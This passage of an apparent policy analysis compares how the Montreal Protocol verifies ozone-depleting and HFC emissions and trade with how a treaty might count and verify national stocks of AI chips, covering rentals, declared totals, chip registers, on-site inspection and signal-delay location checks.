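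It is too early to say whether the rule works, but lawyers and journalists have already found problems. Morrison Foerster thinks the Bureau has made "contestable" claims about whether rentals before the rule were legal, which worries companies that relied on the old advice. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the Bureau published no separate evidence for each of the five countries and no measure of success. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that the Bureau did not estimate how much rented computing power was at stake.

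The government also made the rule in an unusual way. The Bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, which a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen happen before. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) adds that officials skipped the usual round of advance comments. People can comment until 19 January 2027. China's foreign ministry objected that the rule harms Chinese companies and disrupts supply chains.

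The rule's weakest point is probably the word "knowledge". Morrison Foerster advises data centre operators to review how they check their customers, and the Bureau expects them to trace direct and indirect owners. An honest operator can do that when a large Chinese company rents under its own name. It is much harder when the customer is a new firm in a third country that passes the computing power on, as Janford Realtor allegedly did with physical chips. An intermediary is also cheaper to run for rentals than for chips, because it needs no warehouse and doesn't have to relabel boxes.

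### Whose total should include a rented chip

The American rule only has to specify who needs a licence. A treaty with national caps would have to count every rented chip toward some country's total, which could be that of the owner, the host or the user.

Suppose a company in Singapore owns a data centre in Malaysia with 50,000 H100s. It rents 30,000 to a Chinese developer and 15,000 to an American one, while Malaysian firms use the remaining 5,000.

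| Country | Charged to the owner | Charged to the host | Charged to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Malaysia | 0 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 15,000 |

If the treaty counts chips against the owner's country, Singapore uses up 50,000 of its allowance on chips that are abroad and that no Singaporean uses. Ownership records for large companies are at least fairly good. But if the company moves its headquarters to Brazil, the 50,000 shifts from Singapore's total to Brazil's, although the chips stay where they are. Countries with low taxes and few data centres would presumably sell their unused allowances this way.

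Counting chips against the host country's limit is closest to the Montreal Protocol's approach. An inspector can visit a building and count what's inside, and the total doesn't change when a contract ends. Malaysia might object that other countries' computing uses up its limit, since its own firms use only a tenth of the chips. If its limit were 50,000, a Malaysian hospital that wanted chips would have to wait until the data centre gave some up. A larger problem is that Chinese companies could exceed China's limit by renting chips abroad. If that limit were a million H100s and China had reached it, its companies could still use 1,030,000 by renting in Malaysia, and more if they also rented elsewhere. The treaty would cap the world's chips correctly but would not stop any one country from getting ahead, which is what the United States and China would each care about most.

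Counting chips toward the user's country deals with that directly. The 30,000 chips would go into China's total, so Chinese companies would gain nothing by renting abroad. But the treaty would then need a rule for chips rented for only part of a year. If the Chinese developer rents the chips for three months, they add only 7,500 to China's average for the year. Yet 30,000 chips can train in three months the same model that 7,500 would take a year to train, so a yearly average would understate what the developer could do. Using the yearly peak instead would overstate a country's use if its companies rent chips only briefly.

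Users are also hard to identify. Governments would have to rely on the cloud company's records and decide whether a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group is Singaporean or Chinese. The American rule classifies a subsidiary by its ultimate parent company, as the AI Diffusion Framework did.

The November rule uses all three tests. In the example, the Singaporean company would need a licence to bring the chips into Malaysia because of the host country, but an American owner would not. Either would need a licence to serve the Chinese developer, whose 30,000 H100s come to 475 million TPP, about 40 times the threshold. One government can combine the tests because it is only deciding whether to approve a sale, and it doesn't matter if a chip fails two of them.

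Countries in a treaty would all have to count chips the same way. If Malaysia counted by user and China by location, the 30,000 chips would appear in neither country's total. If each used the other's method, the chips would appear in both. The Parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed on a common rule for goods in transit, and officials were still misapplying it more than a decade later.

Counting computing power against the host country's cap seems the most workable basis, since it depends on buildings rather than company records. The treaty could separately limit how much computing power each member's companies rent abroad, using reports from cloud companies, though these will be less accurate. Countries outside the treaty have no cap, so members could only count chips in data centres there against the customer's country, and they would have to learn about the rental from the customer or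 its government.

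## Checking declared totals against independent measurements

Under a national cap, each government calculates its own total, mostly from figures its companies supply, so other countries need independent figures to check it. Under the Montreal Protocol, exporting countries keep their own records of the shipments that importing countries report. Much of the controlled gases also ends up in the air, where scientists can measure it without anyone's permission.

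### Comparing exports with imports

Suppose a Chinese company sells 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 to a buyer in Kenya. China should report exporting 20 tonnes, and Kenya should report importing 20. If Kenya reports only 5, either its clerks missed some paperwork or the other 15 tonnes went somewhere else.

Exporting countries name the destinations of their exports in their annual reports. The Ozone Secretariat adds up what they sent to each country and gives the total to that country's government, which can compare it with its own import records. In April 2025 the Secretariat sent 160 governments their totals for 2023. The check in the other direction is weaker. In 2012 the Parties added a form on which importing countries can name the source of each import, but the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/12* makes the form voluntary. The Secretariat may share the results only with the exporting country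 concerned, and only on request. For 2023, importers named 69 source countries. The Secretariat wrote to all of them, and 34 asked to see the figures.

For 2023, exporters gave a destination for all but 165 tonnes of their exports, or 99.98 per cent by weight. Importers gave a source for all but 114,000 tonnes of their imports, or 82 per cent, up from 53 per cent for 2015. Nearly half of the importing countries named no source at all. These countries import much less on average than the others, but smugglers have often worked through small importers such as Nepal.

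The figures can differ for innocent reasons. A ship that leaves Shanghai in December and reaches Mombasa in January puts the export in one year and the import in the next. Some countries send in incomplete data, and some companies break their own country's import rules without meaning to. Countries also began reporting HFCs in different years, depending on when they joined the Kigali Amendment. This probably explains most of the swings in the world totals, which ought to match:

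| Year | Reported exports (tonnes) | Reported imports (tonnes) | Exports minus imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 211,308 | 212,135 | −827 |
| 2018 | 197,686 | 264,675 | −66,989 |
| 2019 | 238,937 | 429,546 | −190,609 |
| 2020 | 562,749 | 473,487 | 89,262 |
| 2023 | 690,054 | 627,557 | 62,497 |

In 2023 exporters still reported 10 per cent more HFCs than importers did. Some of the difference went to countries that had not yet joined the amendment and so did not have to report HFC imports. Some may have gone to smugglers, but the totals can't show how much.

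Governments had reported 1,107 cases of illegal trade to the Secretariat by April 2026, but the comparison had exposed only five of them. One reason is that the figures arrive late. By April 2025 the shipments of 2023 were between 16 and 27 months old, which is long enough for a dealer using a borrowed company name to disappear. The Secretariat also compiles the import figures by group of chemicals, so an excess of one HCFC can cancel out a shortfall in another.

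Comparing two countries' trade records cannot expose a false label that both sides use. If a Chinese exporter and an Italian importer both declare CFC-12 as HCFC-22, the records agree. In the late 1990s customs data showed rising imports of HCFCs from China into Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands, although European factories could still make their own. EIA took this as a sign that some of the cylinders held CFCs. Both sides' paperwork was in order, so noticing the problem required asking whether the trade made commercial sense.

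In November 2026 the Parties considered proposals to improve licensing and data reporting. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they could not agree and will take the matter up again in 2027.

### The CFC-11 slowdown

Trade records don't include gas that a factory makes and sells in its own country. The best-known example is CFC-11, once used to make the bubbles in insulating foam. World production peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the 1980s. Since 2010, countries have reported to the Secretariat a combined total of less than 500 tonnes a year for all uses.

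Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still holds roughly a million tonnes of CFC-11, which leaks out slowly. Scientists therefore expected emissions to shrink gradually and the concentration in the air to fall a little faster each year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, used air measurements from 12 remote sites run by NOAA, the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, and found that emissions had risen and the concentration was falling more slowly.

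The calculation depends on how fast the gas breaks down. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the air, so roughly 2 per cent of it disappears each year, and new emissions replace part of the loss:

emissions = amount broken down − fall in the amount in the air

NOAA's factsheet of the same name (2018) reports that the concentration of CFC-11 fell by 0.8 per cent a year between 2002 and 2012, so emissions must have replaced the other 1.2 per cent. Between 2015 and 2017 it fell by only 0.4 per cent a year, so emissions were replacing about 1.6 per cent. That percentage is a third higher, but the increase in tonnes was somewhat less than a third because there was less CFC-11 in the air by then. The scientists' full calculation put emissions in 2014 to 2016 about 13,000 tonnes a year (plus or minus 5,000) above the 2002 to 2012 average, a rise of 25 per cent.

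Changes in the wind probably also slowed the decline at ground level to some extent. But computer models reproduced the measurements well only when they included a rise in emissions. From 2013 the gap in CFC-11 concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres also widened by half, which points to new emissions in the north, where most industry is. In the same year, polluted air reaching Hawaii with industrial chemicals typical of eastern Asia began to carry extra CFC-11.

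Old foam was an unlikely source of the extra CFC-11. All the world's foam and equipment would have had to leak at 7 per cent a year, twice the rate of ten years earlier. No one knew of a large enough stockpile either. Somebody was probably making new CFC-11, which would break the treaty.

Establishing this took about five years. The decline slowed in 2013, and by 2016 the researchers were asking at conferences whether the bumps were real or caused by the winds. The paper appeared in May 2018. The countries' reports were punctual enough throughout but showed almost nothing, and because the treaty's compliance review starts from those reports, it had no case to examine.

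### Tracing the gas to eastern China

The remote sites measure air that has already mixed, so a dozen of them can give a world total, but they are poor at locating a source. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used two stations much closer to the suspected sources, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Instruments there measure the air many times a day and record a spike when the wind brings pollution from a particular region. The researchers simulated the winds and worked out which pattern of emissions on the ground would best explain the spikes.

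They found that eastern mainland China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, with an uncertainty of 3,000 tonnes. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide rise, and most of it came from around the north-eastern provinces of Shandong and Hebei. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers' article in Dialogue Earth, adds that the region's emissions had more than doubled, and that the extra gas warmed the climate about as much as London's yearly carbon dioxide emissions. Separate measurements in Taiwan later gave the same increase, with a wider uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes.

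Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase in the few other countries they could check. Much of the world has no monitoring station near enough, so nobody knows where the rest of the extra gas came from.

The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* reports that the agency's investigators went to China in 2018, straight after the first paper, and found foam makers using CFC-11 illegally on a wide scale, mainly in the areas that the second paper later identified. New York Times reporters found much the same. Undercover conversations with foam makers can show who used the gas, which air measurements can't, but they can't show how many tonnes the whole industry uses.

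China sent out inspectors in late 2018 and 2019, closed some illegal factories and announced tougher enforcement. The inspectors found far less production than the air measurements implied, so either the operators hid it well or many factories had already stopped.

World emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, give or take 6,000, to around 52,000 tonnes, slightly below the average for 2008 to 2012. Eastern China's fell to about 5,000 tonnes, some 10,000 less than in 2014 to 2017. That accounts for roughly 60 per cent of the world's decline, give or take 30 percentage points, so producers elsewhere probably cut back too.

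Publicity and inspections probably explain much of the fall in CFC-11 emissions. But emissions of two chemicals that can escape during CFC-11 production fell a year or two before those of CFC-11 itself, so production in eastern China may have started to decline before the first paper came out.

The air measurements also leave the amount of unreported production very uncertain, because they detect the gas that escapes, not the gas that factories make. Most CFC-11 in new foam stays there for years. Unreported production between 2013 and 2018 averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year, depending on how much escaped during manufacture. This production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in foam, which will leak for decades. Even the lowest production figure is 50 times what countries reported.

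### HFC-23

HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, traps 14,800 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over a century and stays in the air for 222 years, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy it as far as practicable and to report their emissions. Plants can burn it, so emissions should be small.

An expert group that advises the Parties, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel or TEAP, sets out the reports for 2024 in TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026):

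| Party | Plants | HFC-23 emissions reported for 2024 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 23 | 937.75 |
| United States | 10 | 56.67 |
| North Korea | 1 | 7.31 |
| European Union | 4 | 1.49 |
| Japan | 3 | 0.04 |
| Russia | 1 | 0.03 |
| Mexico | 1 | 0.0004 |
| Argentina, India and South Korea | 1 each in Argentina and South Korea; India gave no number | 0 |
| Total | | 1,003 |

Measurements of the air put the world's emissions that year at 14,000 tonnes, give or take 1,000. This is a top-down estimate, inferred from outside measurements, whereas a bottom-up estimate adds up what companies and countries report. Top-down estimates peaked at 17,000 tonnes in 2018 and 2019 and have stayed near 14,000 since 2022.

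The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) looked for legitimate sources of HFC-23 that the reports leave out, such as factories that turn HCFC-22 into fluorine plastics. These could add 500 to 2,500 tonnes. Even so, about 10,000 tonnes a year remain unexplained. Tonne for tonne, HFC-23 has 14,800 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, so this is equivalent to about 148 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than three times the EU's HFC quota for 2026.

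The plants reported generating 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024, so by their own figures they released about 4 per cent of it. If they were the source of all the unexplained gas, they would have released nearly half. TEAP questions whether the countries' data include every source, though it doesn't accuse anyone. Its chemicals committee, which has members from several refrigerant manufacturers, could not fully explain why emissions per plant vary so much between countries. Mexico's single plant reported emitting 128.5 tonnes in 2021 and less than half a kilogram in 2024. A new incinerator or a new way of calculating emissions could explain the drop, but countries do not describe their methods in enough detail to tell.

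The Scientific Assessment Panel, which handles the atmospheric side, estimated the gap at 10,500 to 12,500 tonnes for 2022 and 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes for 2023, so it isn't closing. Its full report should appear at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

Governments have responded slowly. HFC-23 was one of the most heated subjects at their 2024 meeting. In 2025 they invited countries to explain their methods, and China, the EU, Peru and Russia sent further information. At the November 2026 meeting in Kigali they adopted a decision that encourages but does not require countries to share emissions estimates based on air measurements, and asks the Scientific Assessment Panel for more analysis. CFC-11 was an easier case because any new production was a breach. With HFC-23, every country involved may legally make HCFC-22 for feedstock, and the argument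 is over how well the plants burn the HFC-23 created as waste.

### Regions without stations

Air measurements from remote sites can show that the world emits too much HFC-23, but locating the source requires stations downwind of the plants. The same problem affects other gases. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* examines a foam-blowing gas whose emissions rose while reported production fell. Given the uncertainties, the regions that existing stations cover could account for all of the rise or none of it.

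The Kigali meeting also discussed new stations, mainly in the global South, where coverage is thinnest. The delegates agreed that these were important but could not settle who would pay, who would own the data, who would be liable if something went wrong, or what a host country would have to do. They adopted no decision. A government might hesitate to host a station because the first country its readings embarrass is likely to be the host or a neighbour.

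### Estimating chip stocks from the factory

Nobody declares national totals of AI chips yet. Analysts already make outside estimates, and a treaty with national caps would need to compare declared totals with them.

Analysts usually start with the chip makers because there are so few of them. They can estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing its quarterly revenue by an average price, but that price is uncertain. If a company sells $50 billion of AI chips, an average price of $25,000 implies 2 million chips, while $30,000 implies 1.67 million. The difference of 333,000 chips is nearly seven times what the AI Diffusion Framework would have let a middle-group country buy through ordinary licences in three years. Analysts can narrow the range with other counts. For example, each advanced chip needs high-bandwidth memory from one of three manufacturers, so the memory they ship limits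 how many chips there can be.

Dividing the world total among countries is harder, because Epoch AI counts chips by owner and has traced only a small share of them to particular buildings. Governments could do better, since they can order cloud companies to say where their chips are, but they can only do this with their own companies.

China shows how much could go undeclared. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 imply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production, plus between 290,000 and 1.6 million from smugglers, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Suppose China had joined a treaty at that point and declared the chips on its territory. If the legal figure is exactly right, outsiders would have expected a total between 1.49 and 2.8 million. The table gives the undeclared stock, in H100-equivalents, for three possible declarations:

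| China declares | If smugglers brought in 290,000 | If 660,000 | If 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million (legal supply only) | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| 1.49 million | 0 | 370,000 | 1,310,000 |
| 1.86 million | 0 | 0 | 940,000 |

Other countries could reasonably reject a declaration of 1.2 million, because it leaves out every smuggled chip. They could not show that 1.49 million was false, because it falls within the range. Yet that declaration could still leave out 1.3 million H100-equivalents, almost as many as China had declared. One percent of the omitted amount, about 13,000 H100s, could reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit for a training run in less than a day.

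The legal figure is uncertain too, because it depends on how many chips Chinese factories make, and their output is harder to track than Nvidia's sales. ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power available to China, including rentals, runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. That 3 million gap is larger than Epoch AI's middle estimate of the whole stock.

China might not want to hide anything, and a government hoping for a larger quota might even overstate its total. But a treaty partner would have to plan for underreporting, and these ranges are wide enough that a government could underreport on a large scale and still declare a total within them.

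### Electricity and satellite images

A hundred thousand undeclared H100s would be hard to detect in China's total electricity use. Each chip draws about 700 watts, or perhaps 1,400 with its share of the server, network and cooling. Running constantly, a hundred thousand of them would therefore use 140 megawatts, or about 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That is roughly 0.01 per cent of the 10 trillion or so kilowatt-hours China uses annually. An aluminium smelter uses about as much electricity to make 90,000 tonnes of metal, and China makes more than 40 million tonnes a year.

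Even the 1.3 million H100-equivalents in the worst case above would add less than 0.2 per cent, and newer chips do more work per watt, so the real figure would be lower. National electricity statistics are nowhere near accurate enough to detect so small an increase, and ordinary economic growth would hide it. The local grid operator would notice a new customer taking 140 megawatts. But in most countries the operator answers to the government whose declaration is in doubt, and an owner can avoid the grid by installing gas turbines.

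Satellites are better at finding individual sites. A large new data centre needs land, a substation and rows of cooling equipment, all visible from above, and an analyst can estimate its power from the number and size of its cooling fans. Dividing that power by 1,400 watts gives only an upper limit on the number of H100s, because the building may be half empty or full of ordinary servers. A government could also put AI chips in an existing data centre, which would change little on the outside.

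Small sites are much harder to spot. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. They expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres work as one, and mention sites of around 5,000 chips as large enough to matter. Such a site would need about 7 megawatts, as much as many factories use, and 260 of them could hold the 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

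Their recommendation is sensible, but it works best for chips that nobody has lost track of yet. For chips already in China, the estimate in the table comes from the supply chain and has a wide range. Scher and Thiergart therefore start with countries' declarations and physical inspections, and use monitoring to make sure the chips stay where the inspectors counted them.

### No common air for chips

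Twelve stations could measure the whole world's CFC-11 emissions because the gas mixes into air that every country shares. Scientists in Hawaii could detect what China's factories released without China admitting an inspector or even agreeing that there was a problem. A chip in a locked building releases nothing comparable, since its heat looks like any other heat and outsiders can't read the data it sends through cables.

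For AI chips, the nearest substitute for atmospheric measurements is the records of the few factories that make them. TSMC makes almost every advanced chip produced outside China, so its records could be compared with declared totals. But TSMC can record a chip only when it leaves the factory, whereas CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and scientists can measure it again every year. TSMC's records also leave out chips from Chinese factories, so this check gets weaker as China makes more of its own.

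Other governments would also have grounds to question a country's declared total if one of its companies released a model that plainly needed more computing power. Their estimate would be rough, however, because the developer could always credit a better algorithm for the model's performance. And a government that had trained a model in secret would be unlikely to release it.

Even if chips left a trace in the air, measurements like those used for ozone would not be good enough for a strict compute cap. The HFC-23 estimate is accurate to about 7 per cent. The same margin on a national stock of 1.86 million H100-equivalents could hide 130,000 undeclared ones, which could do 10^26 FLOP in about nine days. Scientists also needed five years to establish that CFC-11 emissions had risen. NOAA judged in 2018 that the damage to the ozone layer would still be minor if the emissions stopped soon, but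 five years is longer than a typical AI chip is expected to last, according to the MIRI draft.

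## Tools for verifying shipments, chips and data centres

Air measurements can show that a country's reported total is wrong, but they cannot help an inspector find a particular cylinder, so officials also need tools for checking individual shipments and buildings. Governments have tried several under the ozone treaty, and their reports of illegal trade show which ones have caught violators.

### How officers find smuggled gas

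The Ozone Secretariat has sorted its 1,107 cases by the way officers found the gas:

| How officers found it | Cases |
|---|---|
| Random checks | 253 |
| Checks of documents | 188 |
| Physical inspection of shipments | 157 |
| Risk profiling | 29 |
| Intelligence or tip-offs | 25 |
| Handheld refrigerant testers, alone or with another method | 13 |
| Comparing data for discrepancies | 5 |
| Audits after the goods had cleared customs | 4 |
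| Laboratory analysis | 2 |
| A query through iPIC, a system for checking shipments in advance | 1 |
| X-ray scan | 1 |
| The company reported itself | 1 |
| No clear method recorded | 397 |

Random checks, document checks and physical inspections account for 598 cases, about 84 per cent of those with a clear method. Random checks found 253 of these, but their efficiency is unknown because nobody recorded how many shipments officers opened. The 25 cases that began with intelligence or a tip-off may have taken far less work. The Secretariat would like customs services to use more intelligence and risk profiling, since a shipment that no officer picks may otherwise go unnoticed. Two governments with no cases to report credited good cooperation between their agencies, but a country that did not check shipments would also have no cases to report.

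The testers helped surprisingly little. An officer connects one to a cylinder, and it samples the gas and identifies the refrigerant within minutes. That helps only if the label or declaration is wrong. Governments mentioned misdeclaration in 168 cases and mislabelling in 54, so a tester could have helped in at most a fifth of the total. In most of the others, the importer had no licence or quota, or had hidden the cylinders. HFC-134a turned up in 380 cases, more than any other gas, and a tester would have confirmed that it was HFC-134a but not whether the importer had a quota.

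The count probably also understates how often officers use testers. An officer usually tests a cylinder after something else has looked wrong, and the form may then list the random check as the means of detection instead of the tester. Still, a tester's usefulness depends on how well officers choose which cylinders to test.

Banning disposable cylinders has worked better, and it needs no device. Canada, Australia, India and the EU have all done so, and a mechanic or a rival dealer there can spot an illegal cylinder as easily as a customs officer can. Governments recorded 139 cases that involved smuggling disposable cylinders, alone or with other offences. But people who recognise an illegal cylinder may not act on it. In one European survey, 72 per cent of companies had seen refrigerant in disposable cylinders or received offers of it. A careful smuggler can also move the gas into legal cylinders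 first, as the factory in Biratnagar did.

### Asking before the gas is shipped

UNEP OzonAction, the branch of the UN Environment Programme that helps developing countries comply with the Protocol, runs a voluntary online system called iPIC (informal prior informed consent). Before licensing an export, an ozone officer can use it to ask the officer in the importing country whether the buyer is registered and the shipment is wanted. By October 2025, 112 countries and the EU had joined.

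UNEP's *OzonAction's iPIC system helps prevent an illegal shipment of 72 tonnes* (2020) describes how, in March 2020, a Chinese chemical company applied to export 72 tonnes of HCFC-22 to Thailand through a broker. The Chinese office became suspicious and queried Thailand because the order was large, a middleman was involved and several requests for Thailand had arrived recently. Thailand replied at once that the importer was genuine but that its licence named a different Chinese manufacturer. The importer had not asked for any gas from China that year. China refused the export and suspended the company's applications, then found that the company had taken no part in the fraud. Investigators concluded that the broker had made the suspected forgery, and the contact details on the shipping papers led nowhere.

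The average case in the Secretariat's latest batch involved 2.3 tonnes of gas, and that one refusal stopped about 30 times as much. UNEP OzonAction counts more than 7,000 tonnes that iPIC kept out of illegitimate trade over ten years. That is nearly twice the total in the Secretariat's database, which attributes only one case to iPIC.

The two bodies are counting different things. When an ozone officer refuses a licence, the gas never leaves the factory, so there is no seizure to enter in a list of illegal shipments. The Parties also asked for fully proved cases, and a refused application is little proof of illegal trade. Officers refused applications because importers had exceeded their quotas, lacked licences or presented false ones, or because the company names on the two sides did not match. A false licence is fraud, but a mismatched name may be a typing error that the exporter can correct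 before applying again. So the 7,000 tonnes includes an unknown amount of gas that was later shipped legally.

The total could also be too low. Officers checked 250,465 tonnes through iPIC in 2023 and 2024 and recorded refusing 1,895, less than 1 per cent. UNEP never learned what happened to 105,673 of the tonnes checked, or 42 per cent. If officers refused those at the same rate as the rest, they stopped about 1,400 more tonnes.

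The older figures also look unreliable. UNEP OzonAction puts the worldwide average before 2020 at about 100 queries a year, but according to UNEP's account of the Thai case, China alone sent about 300 a year. Use has certainly grown. UNEP's *Controlling trade in ozone depleting substances* (2021) reports 946 queries in 2020, and there were more than 3,000 in 2023.

The Thai shipment failed only because the Chinese office chose to ask, Thailand had a licence record to compare with the application, and both governments wanted to know the truth. iPIC also covers only gas that the exporter declares as a controlled substance, so a dealer who declares it as something else never triggers a query.

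### Following each cylinder

In 2004 the ozone treaty's Secretariat compared reported imports and exports and found that the totals differed by 5 per cent on average, by almost 13 per cent for CFCs and by 74 per cent in one case. Two years later, Brack and colleagues proposed a much more thorough system. They suggested a central office to match every export with the corresponding import, licences for goods in transit, and eventually a formal rule that no shipment could leave without the importing government's consent. They also looked at nine other international agreements that control trade and found that most ran effective licensing without much bureaucracy, some with far more shipments than the ozone treaty has.

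Formal consent would have needed an amendment to the Protocol. According to the study, the largest changes would probably take several years, too long to be much use against CFCs before the 2010 phase-out. The Parties ended up with the cheaper parts, which were the Secretariat's yearly comparison and, on request, iPIC for single shipments. The treaty does not require the importing country's consent to a shipment.

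The United States planned to track cylinders of HFCs within its own market. Under a 2021 rule, importers and producers would have had to put a QR code on every container from January 2025, and companies that refill cylinders would have had to do so a year later. From 2027, nobody could have bought or sold a container without a code. Each code would have linked to a record showing that the gas was legitimate, so a cylinder without a valid code could have been detected anywhere in the supply chain. The same rule would have banned the import and filling of disposable cylinders from July 2025 and their sale from 2027.

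The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down both measures by two votes to one in *Heating, Air Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. Environmental Protection Agency* (June 2023). The majority ruled on EPA's legal authority and did not doubt that tracking would work. The law required EPA to "ensure" that national HFC use stayed under the cap, and EPA had taken this as authority for extra measures. The majority held that the passage was "a math equation, not a grant of regulatory power". Judge Pillard, dissenting, argued that because Congress had required EPA to guarantee a result, it must also have allowed reasonable means of achieving it. She thought the codes would be especially useful against HFCs made illegally inside the country, because these never pass through a port.

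The judges also disagreed about cost. The majority cited estimates of $441 million to $2 billion for the switch to refillable cylinders, and Pillard cited an average of $22 million a year. Both figures can be right, because companies would have had to buy new cylinders at the start and would have saved money later. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2024), the September notice that deleted the two measures, puts the cost of the tracking system at only $7.8 million a year.

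EPA proposed tracking again in October 2023, under a part of the law about servicing equipment. A year later it left tracking out of the final rule and said it would consider the idea further. Its page *Regulatory Actions for Managing HFC Use and Reuse*, updated in May 2026, lists no tracking rule. The allowances, audits and company reports remain, and anyone who throws away a disposable cylinder must first recover the gas left in it.

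QR codes are cheap and familiar, but the plan to use them failed because Congress had not clearly authorised it. A government that wants to track chips would be wise to authorise tracking explicitly in the statute.

### A register of chips

Koopmanschap and Barten record which tools appear in eight proposals for international AI agreements:

| Tool | Proposals that include it |
|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | 7 |
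| A register of where chips are | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Inspections at the request of a suspicious party | 6 |
| Tamper-proof cameras | 5 |
| Limits on how fast chips can exchange data | 5 |
| Verification built into the chip | 4 |
| Kill switches | 4 |
| Licences that the chip itself checks | 3 |

A register would track chips roughly as the QR codes were meant to track cylinders. The factory reports each chip's serial number, the buyer reports the building it goes into, and each later sale or move updates the entry. Suppose Taiwan's factories have sent 100,000 chips to a country, owners there have registered 92,000, and inspectors have confirmed that 3,000 broken ones were destroyed. The register then shows which 5,000 are missing and who had them last. If one turns up in a seized server two years later, investigators can start with its last recorded holder, which they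 cannot do with a cylinder of HFC-134a because it has no such history.

None of this needs new technology, and Nvidia's staff have already done a version of it at Megaspeed's sites. But an owner can register a chip it no longer has and put the serial number on a dummy, so someone has to check the register against working machines.

The register is also accurate only if the factory's records are. TSMC has no particular reason to lie about how many chips it sent to Malaysia, and a large error would show up in its customers' sales figures. But with a Chinese factory making chips for Chinese data centres, one government would oversee both the maker and the owner, so other countries would need inspectors inside the factory. Only three of the eight proposals provide for them.

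Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking of new chips to keep working even if a treaty has to control quite small clusters, because so few factories can make the chips. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden existing chips would fail first. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that the ozone record suggests matter most. Matching each export with an import was technically possible in 2006, and so were the QR codes.

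### Counting machines on site

Scher and Thiergart would begin with physical inspections, which they think could start immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and then install cameras, without needing to see any code or data.

An inspector can't examine every machine in a large building, but a random sample goes a long way. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 servers with eight chips each, and some of them are dummies. If the inspector chooses servers at random and tests each one, this is how many she must test to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy:

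| Dummy servers | Chips missing | Servers to test |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4,000 | about 60 |
| 100 | 800 | about 300 |
| 10 | 80 | about 2,600 |
| 2 | 16 | about 7,800 |

An inspector could detect the theft of a few thousand chips in a day or two. Detecting the loss of 16 chips, the number at which the MIRI draft treaty starts to require registration, would mean testing most of the chips in the building, so inspectors would have to rely on cameras to catch losses that small.

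The sample is useless if the owner chooses the servers or knows the date. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes this point about an American bill that would allow "periodic" audits. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound. Owners who know when inspectors are coming can move things first, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did the evening before an inspection. The 253 cases that random checks exposed also suggest that surprise helps.

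Nuclear inspectors have long used cameras and seals to monitor sites between visits. An inspector who seals a room of servers can tell on her return whether anybody has opened it. But a seal protects goods only until someone has a legitimate reason to break it, as the trade through Nepal showed. Chips would therefore need continuous monitoring, including during repairs and moves. Someone must also watch the recordings, and the other side has to trust that nobody has altered them.

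Inspection is difficult because it requires the government's permission. Thailand willingly answered a question about its own importer, but a government that has hidden chips will be less helpful. It may still let foreign inspectors in, because refusing would look like an admission. If the inspectors choose which servers to check, they don't have to rely on the government's honesty, as iPIC does.

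### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can help prove where it is without a visit. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that should be near Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the answer takes at least 3 milliseconds. From Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, it would take at least 26. The time gives an upper limit on the distance:

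greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that answers a signal from Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the city, which rules out China. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it travel faster than light.

The method is coarse. Cables take detours and equipment adds delays, so a chip can look farther away than it is. The server's location also matters, and one in Hanoi would be much less useful because southern China lies well within 1,000 kilometres of it. Scher and Thiergart consider the key the main security problem. If someone extracted it, another machine could answer in the chip's place. They expect the method to need better protected chips, or an extra processor beside each existing chip. In return, the owner need not let anyone in and reveals only the chip's general location.

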